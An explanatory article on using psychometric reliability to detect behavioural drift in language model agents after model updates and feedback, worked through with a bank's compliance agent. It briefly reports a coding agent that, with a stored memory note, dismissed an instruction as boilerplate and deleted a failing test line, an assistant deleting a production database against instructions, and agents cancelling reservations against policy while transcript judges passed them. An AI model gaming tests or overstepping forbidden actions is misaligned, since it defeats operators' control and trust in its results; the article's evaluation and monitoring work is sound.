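# Measuring the consistency of language model agents across updates and feedback with psychometric reliability

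## What reliability means when the subject is an AI agent

A language model agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, with stored instructions, a memory of earlier work and tools such as a code editor or a customer database. Suppose a bank runs one to answer its staff's questions about compliance rules. The provider retires the model, and the bank installs a successor with the same instructions and memory files. The bank expects to have the same agent as before, but what would show that it does?

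Agents often answer the same question differently when nothing about them has changed, so asking the new agent a few old questions will not show whether it differs from the old one. Psychometricians, who use tests to measure people's abilities and dispositions, have worked on this problem for more than a century. A test score reflects both something real about the person and chance influences on the day, and reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the growing body of work that applies such tests to language models, and warns that the models' sensitivity to prompts and context challenges a basic assumption of the method, that the subject has stable traits.

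### What an agent consists of and how it can change

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a triple, A = (M, Σ, P). M is the model. Σ is the external state that the operator controls: the persona description, the memory and the standing rules. P is the protocol, which covers the task, the prompt format and the scenario framing. A working agent also has tools and run settings. These fit best under P because an operator can change them without changing the model or the memory.

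The notation separates three claims an operator might make. "The new model is good at compliance questions" is a claim about M, and "Our instructions improve its answers" is a claim about Σ. "The agent behaves as it did before" compares A with A′ = (M′, Σ, P), and Kang and colleagues point out that it can be false even when the other two are true. A good benchmark score for the new model is therefore no evidence that the agent's behavior is unchanged. They call a difference between A and A′ drift only when it exceeds the variation between independent runs of the same unchanged agent, where a run is one attempt at one test item.

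A model update changes M. The operator may choose to update, or the provider may change the model without changing the product name. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists silent provider updates among the common reasons studies can't be replicated, and recommends that researchers record the provider, version, date and sampling settings.

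Feedback, meaning ratings, corrections and task outcomes, can change behaviour while M stays fixed. Language models adapt to the text in their input (researchers call this in-context learning), so a correction earlier in a conversation or a note in memory can change what the agent does next. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a coding agent running on the model Sonnet-5 received a task with a contradictory test that no legitimate program could pass, and an instruction not to modify the tests. It left the test alone in all six runs without memory but cheated in all six runs with a stored note. In one of the runs with the note, it wrote that such instructions were boilerplate and then deleted the offending line. Because this is a single item, it shows that a note can have this effect but is little evidence of how often notes do.

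Developers also use feedback in training, which alters the model's parameters. The feedback then reaches the agent as part of a model update, usually along with many other changes, and the operator can no longer trace a change in behaviour to a particular correction.

Finally, a model's settings and the way it is served can affect consistency. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each word is. Operators sometimes set it to zero, hoping for identical runs, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that floating-point non-determinism is another source of inconsistency. Small differences in the arithmetic can lead to different outputs from the same input.

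### True scores and errors

Classical test theory begins with an equation:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average that a subject would obtain over endless independent repetitions of the test. Error is the remainder on any one occasion. It averages zero and is unrelated to the true score, so the two variances add up, and

reliability = true variance / observed variance = true variance / (true variance + error variance).

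*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that most AI evaluations implicitly assume this model. Anyone who reports a benchmark average as an AI model's capability treats each answer as an unbiased but noisy measurement of a fixed quantity.

Error makes up a share of (1 − reliability) of the observed variance. Its square root is the standard error of measurement:

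standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

where SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores. If a set of agents has scores with a standard deviation of 10 points and the test has a reliability of 0.84, the standard error is 10 × √0.16 = 4 points. An agent with a true score of 70 will then land between 66 and 74 about two times in three, provided the errors follow a normal distribution.

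A published reliability coefficient for an agent test means little unless the reader knows which agents were tested, because it depends on how much they differ from one another. *Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) separates absolute reliability, which is the amount of noise, from relative reliability, which compares the noise with the differences between subjects. If the error variance is 30 and the subjects' true scores have a variance of 5, relative reliability is 5/35, or 0.14. If the true scores have a variance of 200, it is 200/230, or 0.87, even though the test is equally noisy. A precise test can therefore have a low coefficient when the subjects are ten agents built on one model with nearly the same instructions. The same test will have a higher coefficient on ten agents from ten developers, because they differ more.

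The bank has only one agent, so there are no differences between subjects to put in the numerator. It can still estimate the standard error directly, by giving the unchanged agent the whole test many times and taking the standard deviation of the results. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* describes each person as having a "propensity distribution" of scores over repetitions, whose width may differ from one person to the next. The same will hold for agents, so a direct estimate is better than a figure borrowed from other people's agents.

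For measuring drift, it is sounder for the bank to treat its agent as one individual than to treat a hundred runs of it as a hundred people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) treats a model as one individual. Other researchers have analysed language models in the second way, although *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) calls that perspective disputable. Runs of an unchanged agent from the same starting state differ only by chance, so counting them as people would mistake chance variation for real differences.

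### Four kinds of reliability

True scores can't be observed directly, so psychologists estimate reliability by repeating part of the measurement and checking how well the results agree. Which part they repeat determines which kind of error they can detect. In the table, an item is one question, scenario or task, and a scorer is whatever turns a run into a score.

| Kind | With people | With agents |
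|---|---|---|
| Test-retest | The same people take the same test on two occasions | The same agents attempt the same items in two batches of runs, with model, state and protocol unchanged |
| Parallel-forms | People take two versions of a test that its makers built to be equivalent | Agents attempt the same items in other wordings, formats or orders of answer options |
| Internal consistency | The questions of one test vary together across people | Items meant to tap one behaviour vary together across agents |
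| Inter-scorer | Two examiners mark the same answers | Two people, programs or models score the same runs |

Parallel forms deserve more attention with agents than they usually get with people, because language models may change their moral views when a list has letters instead of numbers, which people rarely do. Lin cites work in which models' moral judgments shifted when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* summarises another experiment, in which researchers gave 12 models an anxiety questionnaire in alternate forms and with shuffled answer options, and found acceptable reliability for six of them. An operator who retests with one fixed wording would miss this kind of error.

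Internal consistency is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when answers to the items of a test rise and fall together. Language models can lack this consistency in ways that would look absurd in a human respondent. Lin mentions models that endorse both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". Adding up such answers gives a score, but it is hard to see what that score measures.

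High inter-scorer agreement can be misleading. Many agent tests use another language model as the scorer, and Kang and colleagues cite evidence that such judges favour answers for their position, their length or their resemblance to the judge's own output. Two copies of one judge will tend to share these biases and agree for that reason. Agreement with a different kind of scorer, such as a person or a program that checks what the agent did, is useful evidence.

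Test-retest reliability looks like the natural tool for the bank's problem, yet its usual index, the correlation between the two occasions, confounds the two things the bank wants to separate. Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, shows that when errors are independent and the variances stay equal,

test-retest correlation = stability of true scores × reliability.

Stability here is the correlation between the true scores on the two occasions. If a test has a reliability of 0.9 and its subjects have a stability of 0.8, the observed scores correlate at 0.72. A test with a reliability of 0.72 gives the same correlation when its subjects have not changed. An analyst cannot distinguish these two cases from the observed correlation alone.

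An immediate retest helps with agents but not with people, who remember their answers. Suppose someone tests a set of agents twice before an update, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9. If scores from before and after the update correlate at 0.72, dividing 0.72 by 0.9 gives a stability of 0.8. This calculation assumes that errors on the two occasions are independent. If something accidental, such as a confusing phrase or a scorer's quirk, pushes a given agent's score the same way both times, that shared error raises the correlation. By Groh's formula, a test that is half noise, with a reliability of 0.5, will show a correlation of 0.8 on perfectly stable subjects if the errors on the two occasions correlate at 0.6.

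### Keeping one's rank and keeping one's level

"Stable" has two easily confused meanings, and either can be true without the other. *Key insights from studies on the stability of personality disorders*, a review of research that followed people over time, defines rank-order stability as the degree to which individuals keep their position relative to one another, and mean-level stability as the degree to which the average stays the same.

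Suppose ten agents score 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 95, and an update lowers each score by 10 points. The test-retest correlation is 1 because the order of the scores and the gaps between them stay the same, even though every score has changed. If instead five agents gain 10 points and five lose 10, the average does not change, even though every score does.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of score variance that comes from differences between the things measured. Its versions differ in how they treat a shift common to all the scores. A consistency ICC ignores the shift, so it stays at 1 for the ten agents that all lost 10 points. An absolute-agreement ICC counts the shift as disagreement and falls to 0.82. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both when they differ, because a consistency value above the agreement value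 indicates a systematic shift.

Even so, 0.82 would pass as good reliability by common conventions. The figure is high because the ten agents' scores were already far apart before the loss. If they had scored 71, 72, 73 and so on up to 80, the same 10-point loss would have lowered the absolute-agreement ICC to 0.15. The coefficient reflects the loss but is a poor guide to its size, so an operator should also look at the change in points. Rank matters to a buyer choosing among ten agents, but the bank is testing only its own agent and cares about the level of its score.

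### A subject that can be copied but has no fixed identity

The true score has always been an awkward idea in psychology. As *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) explains, its definition requires many independent repetitions, but people who take a test repeatedly learn, tire and grow familiar with it. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, whose 1968 book became the standard statement of classical test theory, addressed this with a thought experiment. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, washes his brain, and asks again. After many rounds, the proportion of favourable answers estimates his true score. *Rejoinder: The Future of Reliability* concedes that this model is out of reach of experiment with human beings.

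An operator can erase an agent's memory between repetitions of a test item, which is only a thought experiment with people. The operator saves a copy of the memory, runs the item, restores the copy, and runs the item again in a fresh session, a thousand times if the budget allows. The agent's true score, meaning its expected score over such repetitions, can therefore be estimated as precisely as the operator is willing to pay for. The reset has to be complete, because an agent that writes to its memory during the test carries something from one run into the next. The model also has to stay the same, because if the provider changes it partway through, the later runs come from a different agent.

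Ellis observes in *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* that the standard definition of a true score doesn't specify what kind of repetition it refers to, so one test can have several reliabilities. An agent's average over a thousand runs of one exact wording is one true score, and its average over many wordings of the same question is another, which may be quite different. The bank's staff phrase their questions as they please, so the average over wordings describes the agent they will use.

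Agents are also worse subjects than people because it is less clear that two scores belong to the same subject. Two scores taken a year apart from one woman belong to the same person, however much she has changed, but no comparable fact ties A to A′ once the model is replaced. Perrier and Bennett, in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), split the question of whether an agent remains the same into measurable parts. Identifiability measures whether the agent's active identity ingredients lie within a set distance of a reference version. Continuity is high when each step changes those ingredients only a little. Consistency is a behavioural measure of whether the agent answers questions about its identity the same way over independent runs.

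An agent can stay close to its previous version at every update and still end up far from its reference version. Suppose each of ten updates moves an agent by 0.05 on a distance scale from 0 to 1. Continuity is 0.95 at every step, but if all the moves go in the same direction, the agent ends up 0.5 from its reference, far outside a tolerance of, say, 0.2. Somebody has to decide whether to compare the agent with last month's version or with the version the bank originally approved, because that choice can't be derived from a statistic.

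Measuring drift does not require a view on whether agents have minds, because the method needs only regularities in their behaviour. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) likewise proposes treating agents as "psychometric subjects" without assuming that they are psychological subjects in the human sense.

### Dependability and validity are separate questions

Engineers call a product reliable if it works when people need it. Rabanser and colleagues divide this kind of reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on the harm done when something goes wrong. They tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One case that motivated their work was an assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding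 it.

Their measure of outcome consistency for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. This formula describes an agent on a task, whereas psychometric reliability describes a set of scores, so one can be high when the other is low. If ten agents pass every item on every run, each has a consistency of 1, but their scores don't differ, so the reliability coefficient is undefined. The coefficient alone therefore can't show whether an agent is erratic or worth buying.

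A score is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Noise limits a score's validity, but a consistent score can still be invalid. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin remark that an agent may write "I may be wrong" in every answer, with excellent test-retest agreement, and still be badly calibrated. Tests made for people may also fail to measure the same traits in language models. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* examines the questionnaire item "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which psychologists use as a sign of open-mindedness. That trait explains about 36% of the variance in people's answers to the item, but only about 6% in the language model's answers. The item may measure open-mindedness badly in models, or the models' answers may not follow the human pattern of traits at all. In either case, a stable score on the item would not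 be evidence of stable open-mindedness.

The natural check is to compare a model's test scores with its behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* does this for tests of sexism, racism and morality, using realistic tasks. An operator who wants to know whether an agent will follow rules should likewise watch how it acts when following them is inconvenient.

### Wanted and unwanted change

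Stability is not always desirable. Operators install new models because the old ones make mistakes, and users correct agents to change them. An agent that gives the same wrong answer before and after a correction has perfect test-retest agreement. Rabanser and colleagues similarly note that taking the same path to a solution every time is valuable where auditors must follow the steps, but may be less desirable in open-ended creative work.

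In the statistical sense, drift is any change larger than the variation of the unchanged agent, whether the change is good or bad. The bank therefore needs to decide which behaviours should change and which should stay the same. Its model update should raise the share of correct answers about the rules without making the agent more willing to skip a required check when a manager is in a hurry. If an employee corrects the agent about the deadline for a form, the correction should change its answers about that deadline but not about other forms. The bank should write this list before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is too easy to justify almost any shift as an improvement.

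## Choosing which behaviour to measure

Once the bank has listed the behaviours that an update should not change, it needs a way to score each one. A score can come from what the agent says about itself, a scorer's judgement of its conversations, or a record of what it does in tasks. The choice can determine whether a test detects any drift. When Kang and colleagues replaced an agent's model, its stated commitment to the rules stayed near the top of the scale, but its actions under pressure changed.

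### What the agent says about itself

A questionnaire is the easiest source of data to set up. It needs no tools or simulated database, and it needs no scorer because the answers are already numbers. Many researchers have borrowed questionnaires written for people, usually ones that measure the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

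In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' questionnaire answers predict their behaviour. They gave 12 chat models questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and self-regulation, followed by tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again alongside a user's contrary opinion. Other tasks measured social bias and how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. The researchers combined three system prompts with three temperatures and ran each combination three times, giving 27 outputs per condition.

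Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also told the models to play an agreeable character and tested whether the scores could predict that instruction. Self-rated agreeableness strongly predicted it, with standardised regression coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4 across three wordings of the instruction. For sycophancy, which correlates with agreeableness in people, the coefficients were between −0.05 and 0.32. An operator who rewrites a persona after an update and checks the result with a questionnaire could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent's old behaviour has returned.

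A model's answers to a personality questionnaire can be repeatable without predicting its behaviour. Han and colleagues found that training a raw language model to be a chat model cut the variability of its Big Five answers by 40%, but these steadier answers did not predict behaviour.

One objection is that the Big Five are a poor test, since broad traits only weakly predict specific acts in people too. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a meta-analysis in which people's self-reported self-control correlated at only 0.10 with their performance on related tasks. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) addressed this objection by asking 11 models narrower questions about their attitudes and intentions in the task that followed. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and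 behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average across three tasks, while Big Five scores still did not predict behaviour.

Most of that link depended on the questions and the task sharing a conversation. When they were in separate sessions, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, and only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. The correlation for honesty fell less, from 0.67 to 0.53. The likely reason is that a question about sycophancy stays in the model's context and influences what it does next. A bank that asks its agent about rule-following just before testing it may change the behaviour it wants to measure, so the questions and the test belong in separate sessions.

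Human vocabulary doesn't fully explain the mismatch between self-reports and behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) used a questionnaire written for language models, and self-reports still correlated at only 0.09 with human ratings of behaviour. Self-report is the right source when the statement itself matters, for example if the bank needs its agent to tell staff that it can't give legal advice.

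### What a scorer makes of its conversations

Observer ratings take more work because someone has to produce the conversations. In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) gave each of 100 agents 15 observers, which were language models playing friends, relatives or colleagues. Each observer talked with its agent in five scenarios, for a total of 7,500 dialogues, and then filled in a personality questionnaire about it. Five to seven observers per agent would have been enough, because adding more changed the average ratings little. In a small comparison with human raters, observer ratings correlated more strongly with the human ratings than self-reports did on openness (0.48 against −0.25) and agreeableness (0.85 against 0.63), but slightly less strongly on extraversion.

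Observers who see only the conversation can miss a bad action if the conversation is pleasant. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 episodes in which agents handled requests from airline and retail customers. A language model judge that read the transcripts gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with a check of the final database only 56.2% of the time. In 11 of the episodes that people also labelled, the agent changed the database against policy, for instance by cancelling a reservation that it should have refused to cancel. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the version, and a stronger judge passed six. When the stronger judge was given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes.

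A simple rule caught all 11 without calling a model, by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred. The rule has an advantage over the judge because it uses advance information about which tasks call for a change, but it misses changes made at the right time with the wrong content. Even so, the comparison suggests that the judge's 98.2% agreement with itself is not enough reason to accept it.

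Judges do much better when the question is narrow. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists and a language model applied the same fixed criteria to 100 agent records, and the scores matched exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items. Where they differed, the model most often gave full credit for a criterion that the agent had only partly met. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports 96% agreement between its judge and people, also on specific criteria. The bank should therefore ask its scorer whether the agent mentioned the missing signature before it approved the payment. Asking whether the agent handled the case well could lead the judge to reward good manners.

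### What the agent does

Actions are the source that takes the most work to set up. The bank needs a copy of its customer database that the agent can safely damage, working tools, and a correct outcome for every item. A program can then compare the resulting records. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared which tools an agent called, in what order and with what arguments, over repeated identical runs of 19 tasks. Runs succeeded 90.2% of the time where the choice and order of tools were highly consistent, and 61.2% of the time where they were not. Variation in the arguments was not significantly related to success. An operator with little time could begin with the tools and their order, unless an argument matters most, such as the amount of a payment.

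Action records can also mislead, because a tool call passes through several layers of software before it runs, and any of them can alter it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 10 harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, and found that all of them changed some calls. Judges who read only the records blamed the model for 95.1% of the failures in a commercial product, although the software layers had caused more than half. If the provider updates the harness in the same week as the model, the bank could mistake an altered call for a change in the model's behaviour. The bank should therefore log both the call the model wrote and the call the tool received.

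The program that reads the record can introduce errors. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared each stated decision with the move that followed. A program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch in 22% to 26% of decisions for two models, but the text often mentioned several possible moves and the program had picked the wrong one. When the models wrote their decision after a fixed label, the mismatch rate fell below 2%.

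Behavioural tasks are often less reliable than questionnaires in people, so psychologists might object to this preference for actions. *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* describes research on about 1,500 people in which risk-taking tasks had lower test-retest reliability than questionnaires. Part of the reason, according to *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, is that a task captures one performance at one moment, while a questionnaire asks about behaviour in general. The bank can remove most of this disadvantage by repeating a task a hundred times from the same saved state. Another reason, described in *The reliability paradox*, is that a task can produce a robust effect in a group and still be poor at telling individuals apart. This matters less to a bank with only one agent.

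### Finding traits in the records of 80 models

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, searched existing records for behaviours that set one model apart from another, rather than choosing behaviours in advance. They collected 345,667 trajectories (step-by-step records of runs) from 21 public benchmarks. They removed unsuitable ones, such as very short runs and runs from unidentified harnesses, then took at most 30 from each combination of model, task and harness. This left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models.

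Each trajectory has 318 candidate features. A language model labelled every step with categories such as planning, reasoning or executing, and 211 of the features describe how often these categories occur, which occur together, in what order, and at what stage of the run. The other 107 come from a dictionary that psychologists use to count kinds of words, such as pronouns and negations.

A model may seem terse only because its harness asks for short messages. To deal with this, Zhao and colleagues fitted an equation to each feature:

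feature value = overall mean + task effect + harness effect + model effect + residual

They then subtracted the estimated task and harness effects. The equation used to estimate these effects has to include the model effect too, because otherwise the estimate for a harness that ran mostly one model would include that model's habits. The adjustment assumes that a harness shifts all models by the same amount. If a harness makes one model terse and another chatty, some of its influence remains.

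The features then had to pass three filters.

| Filter | What it requires of a feature | Threshold | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half reliability | Models' averages on a task agree between two random halves of their trajectories | At least 0.7 | 179 |
| Cross-task correlation | Models that score high on one kind of task tend to score high on others | At least 0.3 | 118 |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Enough of the variance lies between models and not between trajectories of one model | At least 0.10 | 79 |

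For split-half reliability, the researchers correlated the two halves of the data and corrected the result with the formula 2r/(1 + r), because an average over half the data is noisier than one over all of it. The corrected value had to reach 0.7, a conventional minimum in psychology, so a raw correlation of 0.54 was enough to pass. They set the threshold for the cross-task correlation at 0.3 because people's behaviour is rarely more consistent than that from one situation to another.

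An ICC of 0.10 looks much too low, since it leaves 90% of the variance between trajectories of the same model. The standard deviation within a model is then three times the standard deviation between models. Take two models whose true averages differ by one between-model standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, one run of each will put the two models in the right order only 59% of the time. With 100 runs of each, the averages will be in the right order 99% of the time. In general, the average of k independent runs has a reliability of

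k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

which is 0.53 for 10 runs and 0.92 for 100 when the ICC is 0.10. Zhao and colleagues had about 350 trajectories per model, so even a feature that barely passed could give a dependable average, though the formula is too generous when runs share a task and so are not fully independent. The bank can use such a feature to compare two large batches of runs. It should not conclude anything from one run in which the agent planned less than usual.

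Factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together, reduced the 79 remaining features to six traits. Two describe how a model works. A planful model keeps stating what it will do next, and a deliberate one analyses what it has just seen before it acts. The other four describe how it writes: talkative (full sentences instead of terse notes), responsible (words such as "we", "you" and "please"), energetic (cheerful narration such as "let me check") and absolutist (words such as "never" and "all"). These names can mislead, since a model can score high on "responsible", which measures courteous wording, and still ignore the bank's rules.

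The labels behind the two working traits may also be inaccurate. A person also labelled 56 of the steps and found planning in 11 of them, while the labelling model found it in 22. Over all categories, agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) was low, at 0.30. A labeller that makes the same mistakes every time can still produce features with excellent split-half reliability. The word counts do not depend on this labeller.

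The six traits were only weakly related to the models' self-reported Big Five scores. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Energetic and extraversion, which seem closely related, correlated at 0.07. The chat models that Han and colleagues tested are now old, but this sample includes models released in 2026, so the gap between self-report and behaviour persists in newer models.

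### Why successive products are not a retest

Newer models in the sample were more planful (a correlation of +0.42 with release date), less responsible (−0.68) and less energetic (−0.53). These figures describe products from many developers, so they don't forecast what the next update will do to a particular agent. Part of a trend may reflect which companies were releasing models at the time. In the terms used earlier, M changed from product to product, but nobody held the external state Σ and the protocol P fixed, and statistical adjustment for task and harness is a weak substitute for that control. The scores are also relative to the other models in the sample, so adding new models can change the score of a model that has stayed the same.

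Some individual scores show how hard it is to detect drift in such data. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated June and October 2024, score 4.33 and 1.67 on the responsible trait, a large difference given that one unit is one standard deviation across models. The sample also lists Claude Opus 4.5 under two labels, one with a date and one without, which probably refer to the same model. They score −0.66 and 2.38 on the absolutist trait, a gap of about three standard deviations. If the model is the same, the gap must come from something else, such as differences in tasks, harnesses or settings. Absolutist is the least stable of the six traits, so this may be an extreme case. Still, without repeated measurements of an unchanged agent, we can't tell how much of the gap between the two Sonnet versions has similar causes.

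### Choosing behaviours for one agent

Zhao and colleagues' filters select behaviours that distinguish models across many tasks, whereas the bank wants to detect important changes after an update. Deleting a customer's record without permission may be so rare in every model that it would fail the ICC filter, but an update that made it common would be the most important change the bank could discover.

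The bank should start by choosing a behaviour whose change would have consequences for it. The description should be narrow enough for two people reading the same record to agree on whether the behaviour occurred. "Compliance" is too broad, but "approves a payment without the second signature when a manager says it is urgent" specifies an act, a rule and a situation, and a program can check for it.

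Next, the bank should find where the behaviour leaves a record, and prefer a tool call or a changed database entry to anything the agent says about the behaviour. If the agent has to state a decision, it should do so after a fixed label. Some behaviours, such as expressing doubt, exist only in the wording. For these, the bank needs a scorer with specific criteria, and people should score a sample of the same runs to check the scorer.

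The last step is to write candidate items and try each one several times on the unchanged agent. Most of the items kept in the bank should be ones the agent sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Suppose an update cuts the odds of success on an item to a third. If the agent used to succeed half the time, its success rate falls from 50% to 25%. If it used to succeed 98% of the time, the rate falls only to 94%, and detecting the change would take about seven times as many runs. An item's setting can also affect how easy a change is to detect. In Im's episodes without added safeguards, agents made forbidden database changes in 19.3% of the airline episodes but only 0.8% of the retail ones, so an update that halved the rate of these changes would be far easier to detect with airline items.

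Choosing items by their pass rates in a few trial runs can make an unchanged agent appear to improve. An agent that passes an item 95% of the time will sometimes pass it in only two of four runs, and the item will then be kept in the bank as medium-hard. On the next measurement, its pass rate will probably return to its usual level. Evaluators should therefore discard the trial runs after choosing the items and measure the old agent again with fresh runs. They should also finish choosing items before they see any results from the new agent.

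A few items on which the agent never fails are still worth keeping if a failure would be serious. They can't measure small drift, but if the unchanged agent has never deleted a record in hundreds of runs and the updated agent does so once, somebody should read that run.

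## Measuring how much an unchanged agent varies

The bank has chosen its items and discarded the trial runs it used to choose them. Before it installs the new model, it needs to know the noise floor, which is how much the old agent's scores differ between two measurements when nothing has changed.

The noise can be as large as the improvements that developers announce. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions. Picking one run per question put the models in the wrong order 29.3% of the time.

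### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is the most familiar source of variation. A language model gives every possible next word a probability and draws one at random, and an unusual draw early in a task can change everything that follows. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent two small models the same prompts 20 or 30 times and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At a temperature of 0.7, the result was 0.99 for both models, so nearly every answer was new. At a temperature of zero, it was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI hosted, and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b, which ran locally. A perfectly repeatable model would score 0.03 to 0.05 rather than zero, because its single answer still counts as distinct. Any change of wording also counts as a new answer, so these figures exaggerate how much the content changed.

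Even at a temperature of zero, small differences in the arithmetic can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. According to Rabanser and colleagues, these differences can come from how many requests the server processes together and how the chip schedules its work. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, repeated scores still had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points at temperature zero.

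The bank should measure its agent at the temperature it uses every day, and check that the temperature setting has an effect. Mehta set Gemini 3 Pro's temperature to 0.7 and got identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs. The model's actions began to vary only after Mehta changed a second sampling setting, top-p, which limits the choice to the more likely words.

Tools and computing resources also add variation. A web search returns different pages from one day to the next, and a database may respond too slowly. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources. Time limits can also lower scores when a server is slow. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) stopped any run that reached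 120 seconds and counted it as a failure, even if the agent was about to give the right answer.

Finally, the scorer can vary. A program with fixed rules always gives the same run the same score, although that score depends heavily on the rules chosen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 81.5% of Mehta's questions right under loose text matching and 43.6% under exact matching. A language model judge may give the same run different scores. The bank can measure this by having the judge score a sample of saved runs twice.

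### Daily and weekly cycles

Demand on a provider's servers varies over the day and the week, and answers might get worse when the servers are busy. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such a pattern in a fixed version of GPT-4o. They asked it the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The question had four answer options, each worth a quarter of a point. The 6,930 answers had a mean score of 0.632 and a standard deviation of 0.260, with no significant upward or downward trend.

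They then averaged each batch of ten and used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves. Six waves passed their significance test, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. None had a period of exactly 24 hours, which they attribute to a daily rhythm that changes over the week. Together the waves accounted for 20.3% of the variance of the ten-run averages and moved the score by 0.139 from lowest to highest point. If this is right, a bank that tests its old agent when scores are highest and its new one when they are lowest could see a drop of almost 14 points that the update didn't cause.

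However, the evidence for cycles of this size is weak. If the runs differed only by chance, averages of ten runs would have a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.0068. The published figures imply an actual variance of 0.0069, while cycles as large as those reported would have raised it to about 0.0080. The significance test also checked nearly 90 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so about four should have appeared significant by chance. The study covers one question and one model, and Tschisgale and Wulff did not test whether server load was the cause.

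They recommend sampling at even intervals, at least once a day, for one or more full weeks. This advice is still sound, because spreading runs over time takes almost no extra effort.

### A procedure for the noise floor

The bank can measure its noise floor in two weeks:

1. Save a copy of the agent's instructions and memory. Record the model version, sampling settings, harness version, time limits and computing resources, and keep them all the same.
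2. Replace live tools with copies that always return the same result for the same call. If the bank wants to include the variation its staff will meet, it should keep the live tools and log what they return.
3. Run every item once in each of ten rounds, spaced 17 hours apart, so that the rounds fall at different times of day and fit into one week. Shuffle the items in each round. Start every run in a fresh session with the saved memory restored.
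4. Do the same in the second week.
5. Score all the runs together, in random order, with one version of the scorer that cannot see which week a run came from.
6. Compare the two weeks, both overall and item by item.

Suppose the bank has 40 items, which gives 400 runs a week. A run on an item with pass rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.09 at 90%. If the variance averages 0.15 across the items, one week's overall score has a standard deviation of √(0.15/400), or 1.9 percentage points. The difference between two weeks' scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 2.7 points, so about 95% of differences will be smaller than 5.4 points. A three-point drop after the update would therefore be no evidence of drift.

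The bank should use this range as its noise floor, rather than the one difference it observed, which could be close to zero by luck. Differences in difficulty between items don't enter the calculation, because both weeks use the same items. For a given average of p(1 − p), the width of the range depends on the total number of runs, however the bank divides them between items and repeats.

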